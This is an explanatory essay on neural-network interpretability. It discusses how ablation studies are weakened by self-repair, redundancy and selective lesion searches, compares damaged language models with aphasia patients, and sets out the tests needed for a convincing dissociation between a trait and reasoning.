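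In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues switched off one attention layer at a time while a model recalled facts, and found that another layer would increase its contribution to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. It occurred even in a model trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so favors the development of back-ups. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found similar self-repair in several families of models when they switched off single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair varied a lot between prompts. It was usually incomplete, but sometimes it more than made up for the loss of the head.

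Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms. One is the rescaling step before the final scores, which brings the stream to a standard length. Suppose the stream is (6, 8), where the first number favours the correct answer, and one head supplies 2 of the 6. The stream has length 10, so rescaling it to length 1 turns the first number into 0.60. Removing the head leaves (4, 8), which has length 8.9, so the first number becomes 0.45 after rescaling. It would have been 0.40 if the model still divided by 10, so rescaling has made up for almost a quarter of the loss. In real models, they found that rescaling could make up for as much as 30% of a head's direct effect.

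The other mechanism involves late MLP neurons that lower the score of whichever answer the earlier layers promote. Suppose the earlier layers add 5 to the answer's score and these neurons take away 40% of that, leaving 3. If a researcher removes a head that supplied 2 of the 5, the earlier layers add 3 and the late neurons take away only 1.2, leaving 1.8. The score falls by 1.2, although the head had contributed 2.

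An ablation therefore measures only the part of the neurons' contribution that the rest of the model can't replace, which may be much less than the whole. If a model's GSM8K score stays the same after its agreeableness neurons are removed, those neurons may still have contributed to its arithmetic before the ablation. Self-repair can also preserve a trait, so an ablation that leaves the trait unchanged doesn't prove that the neurons didn't contribute to it.

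### Losing one of two copies

An ability can also survive without any later layer compensating, if the model has two sets of neurons that can each largely support it alone. Normal performance after losing one set can therefore be misleading, as it can be with brain damage. People who have lost the front of one temporal lobe to epilepsy surgery usually score normally on standard tests of word meaning, while people with partial damage on both sides are clearly impaired.

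Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues (2013), in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, reproduced this in a small neural network with a left and a right group of hidden units. The network learned to connect the names, descriptions and appearance of 48 objects. The researchers then removed the same number of connections either from one group or equally from both. Removing one side completely had a fairly small effect, but removing half the connections on each side almost wiped out the network's ability to tell objects apart.

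To explain the difference, they used a simpler version of the network and measured how similar its activity was when it received an object's name and when it received the object's picture. In an ideal intact network this similarity is 1. Let $R_l$ and $R_r$ be the shares of connections left on the two sides. On a damaged side, the similarity falls to $R$, and so does the weight of that side in the total. Combining their equations gives

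$$\text{similarity} = \frac{R_l \times R_l + R_r \times R_r}{R_l + R_r}$$

which is an average of the two sides, weighted by how much activity each still supplies.

| Connections removed in total | All from one side | Half from each side |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The badly damaged side does little harm because it sends little signal, so the intact side determines the result. When both sides are damaged, their signals are equally distorted. The formula even predicts that destroying one side completely does less harm than destroying half of it.

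If a model had two sets of neurons that could each support reasoning alone, and one of them also produced a trait, zeroing that set would remove the trait and leave the GSM8K score almost unchanged. This would look like a dissociation between the trait and reasoning, but the model's reasoning would now depend on the other set, and a later edit to that set could ruin it.

The formula also suggests why raising neurons' activations may do more harm than switching the neurons off. If one side were totally distorted but kept its full weight, the similarity would be the average of the two sides, $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$, no better than if both sides had lost half their connections. NPTI raises activations, so its distorted signal doesn't fade. That could contribute to its large GSM8K losses, though nobody appears to have compared raising and zeroing the activations of the same personality neurons.

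Language models show signs of redundancy as well. When Roll and colleagues damaged a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, they detected no language symptoms. When they zeroed a quarter of the MLP gate weights in several layers at once, the rate of repetition loops reached 41%. The same damage to one part of the attention blocks gave a rate of only 2%. Unlike Schapiro and colleagues, they didn't keep the total damage equal, so some of the difference between one layer and several may come from the greater total damage.

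### Aiming the lesion

Researchers choose which parts of a model to ablate, often by whether ablating them produces the effect they hope to find. A stroke, by contrast, destroys whatever tissue loses its blood supply, regardless of which tests the patient will later take.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to make language models tell the story of Cinderella, or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, as people with aphasia do. The researchers trained a classifier on patients' transcripts to recognise several types of aphasia, including Broca's, in which grammar is broken, and Wernicke's, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. The classifier also learned to recognise the meaningless loops and stray symbols that damaged models often produce.

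The researchers then used the classifier to choose which attention heads to switch off. They switched off each head alone and ranked the heads by the probability the classifier assigned to the resulting answer showing the target type. They switched off more and more heads in that order until the probability passed one half, and finally restored every head they could without the probability falling back below one half.

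This search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target. Six other methods, guided by the transcripts or by similarity to them, each succeeded in between 2 and 10 of the 42. One of the least successful came from *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models* (Wang and Li, 2025), which also disrupted parts of a model to reproduce patients' behaviour. The comparison favours this search because it was designed to satisfy the same classifier that judged success. However, human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers.

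Someone who saw only those answers might conclude that the models have one set of heads for grammar and another for meaning. Other results from the same experiments contradict that:

- The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in the same model shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. Over all pairs, this was three times as many as expected by chance.
- Heads that made an answer more Broca-like when switched off usually made it more Wernicke-like too. The median rank correlation was 0.93.
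- On new prompts, the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced their intended type in only 1 of 184 answers.

The lesions did cause lasting damage, but it was general. The damaged models got a median of 4 out of 15 short questions on comprehension and repetition right, compared with 8.5 for the same models intact. On two MMLU subjects, the typical lesion cut the probability of the correct answer to about 41% of its previous value. The selective deficit appeared only in the answer where the search had found it.

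Steering in the same study suggests that the lesions failed on new prompts partly because each was fitted to a single answer. The researchers built a direction for each aphasia type from all the available transcripts and added it to intact models. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 steered answers, compared with 1 of 139 answers from the same models with lesions. However, the Broca and Wernicke directions were mostly the same, with median cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.90.

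Searching for a selective edit to a trait carries the same risk. Suppose editing one in a hundred random sets of neurons happens to lower an agreeableness score and spare GSM8K performance on a small test. Someone who tries 500 sets has a 99% chance of finding at least one such set. Testing again on new questions would expose most of these accidents.

A selective edit that passes the second test is useful however researchers found it, but whether it shows that the trait and reasoning are separate depends on how they chose the neurons. An edit that leaves out neurons important for GSM8K will tend to preserve performance on GSM8K, even if most of the trait's neurons were among those left out. Christ and colleagues' filter, for instance, removed most of the top mathematics weights from the list. To test for separation, researchers should choose the neurons from the trait alone and only then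 measure reasoning.

### Do damaged models resemble patients?

If damage impaired language models in the same ways it impairs people, that might be a reason to expect the models to have similar parts, including a language system that reasoning doesn't need. The evidence is mixed, partly because the studies compare different things.

Roll and colleagues scored models and people for the same symptoms. Their 6,000 human samples came from a database of people with and without aphasia, and 5,000 of them were from people with aphasia. The table shows how often some of the symptoms appeared.

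| Symptom | Human samples | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in models than in people. In a smaller set that experts checked, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, compared with three in models. Fifty of 306 human samples fitted the pattern of a classical type of aphasia, but none of 255 model samples did.

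Some of the gap comes from how the models generated text. They always output the most probable next token, which encourages loops, and symptoms combined differently when the researchers made the choice of token more random. Still, types of aphasia differ in both the number and the mix of symptoms, whereas damaging different components of a model mainly changed the number. That is closer to what we would expect if the components shared a resource, although damaging attention produced a reliably different mix of symptoms from damaging MLPs.

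In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) at the University of South Carolina report a closer match. They added random noise to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model, one layer at a time, and gave it picture-naming and sentence-completion tests designed for patients. They had already used patients' data to build a formula that predicts where a person's brain damage is from the kinds of errors they make. They applied this formula to the model's errors and compared the predicted damage with the real damage of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The predictions matched these patients better than random patients in 67% of cases for naming and 68% for sentence completion, but the average improvement in correlation was small, at 0.013 and 0.071.

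This is weak evidence about how the model works. The formula predicts brain damage from error rates, and the five patients have nearly the same error rates as the model, so their damage should resemble the prediction wherever the model's error rates came from. Made-up error rates within the patients' range would probably pass the test too. The study does show that a damaged model can make errors in proportions that also occur in patients.

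The journal *Patterns* published what appears to be a version of this study in November 2026, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. In Europa Press' *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA* (2026), Fridriksson says the patterns of failure correspond, not the actual structures.

In a more demanding comparison from the same university, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tested whether 88 patients and the same kind of damaged model failed on the same pictures out of 175. The damaged model tended to name correctly the pictures that patients most often named correctly (a rank correlation of 0.50, up from 0.13 before the damage). Six of eight response categories matched in this way. The exceptions were real words that only sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat", and invented words unrelated to it.

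The researchers had predicted both exceptions, because the model has no stage at which it assembles the sounds of a word. They already had some evidence for this prediction, since their earlier work had found that sound-alike errors were rare in the model. A match in difficulty may also have a simpler cause than a shared architecture, such as rare words being hard for both patients and models. Excluding missing answers, the most common type of error on a picture was never the same for patients and the model.

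Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, used six language models to predict the brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Zeroing the 1% of weights most important to all three languages reduced the accuracy of the predictions by 60%. But in one model this also raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, and a model that can no longer handle language would probably predict activity in language areas badly. Zeroing weights important for a single language was more informative, because it left the model working overall and mainly weakened predictions for native speakers of that language.

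These studies suggest that language models and people tend to find the same words and sentences hard, but resemble each other much less in how they fail. This resemblance is too limited for us to assume that the finding that people can reason without their language areas also applies to models. Dissociation logic requires a model to have separable parts and a test that can reveal them despite redundancy and selection, but it doesn't require the model to resemble a brain.

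### What researchers can do to a model but not to a patient

Some of these difficulties have remedies that neurology lacks. A researcher can test a model before damaging it, repeat the damage exactly, and then undo it. Yang and colleagues applied their damage with 50 different sets of random noise, which produced about 37 million attempts at naming a picture. The correlation with patients' success stayed between 0.49 and 0.51, so no single random lesion could explain it.

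A researcher can also record every neuron before and after an ablation to detect self-repair. If removing a neuron should lower the correct answer's score by 2 points but lowers it by only 0.5, the recordings show which later parts supplied the missing 1.5. The researcher can prevent this repair by holding all later layers at their original activations, which isolates the neuron's direct effect on the output. However, a neuron that computes an intermediate result in reasoning may matter only because later layers use that result, so it would seem to do nothing with those layers frozen.

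Researchers can also control when the damage occurs. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, 53 of the 54 successful lesions lost their effect when the heads were turned off only after the model had read the prompt. The impairment in those cases therefore depended on disrupting how the model read the question. The same approach could show whether trait neurons matter for understanding a mathematics problem or for writing out the solution.

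Restoring part of a lesion can help to find the neurons responsible for a side effect. If an edit lowers both agreeableness and the GSM8K score, researchers can restore the neurons in small groups and look for a group that raises the score without bringing back the trait. The aphasia study shows why this needs a control. Restoring a single head usually ended the aphasia-like answer, but 80% of the new answers were scrambled and only 13% resembled normal speech. Removing a random direction from the model's activations ended almost as many of the effects as removing the direction for the target type. Because a change can end a symptom without repairing the model, restoration should bring back correct answers, and do so more often than restoring random neurons does.

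### A convincing dissociation

Suppose researchers select one set of neurons using only prompts about agreeableness, and another using only mathematics problems. Without changing either set afterwards, they test the model on new questions with each set switched off separately and with both switched off together. The scores below are invented.

| Neurons switched off | Agreeableness (out of 5) | GSM8K |
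|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 75% |
| Trait neurons | 2.5 | 74% |
| Reasoning neurons | 4.4 | 45% |
| Reasoning neurons and random neurons | 4.4 | 44% |
| Both selected sets, if separate | 2.4 | 44% |
| Both selected sets, if the trait neurons are a back-up | 2.4 | 20% |

The second and third rows of scores form a double dissociation, but they would be the same whether or not the trait neurons could take over for the reasoning neurons. Only switching off both sets distinguishes the two cases. Switching off random neurons matched to the trait neurons shows how much further the score falls when an already damaged model loses any extra neurons.

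The result would be stronger if it held over a range of edit strengths, if restoring the trait neurons brought agreeableness back, and if repeating the whole procedure on another model, including the selection of neurons, produced the same pattern. No tests can rule out every back-up, because the back-up neurons might be on neither list. But freezing the later layers, or switching off the trait neurons together with many different parts of the model, would show whether a back-up is likely.
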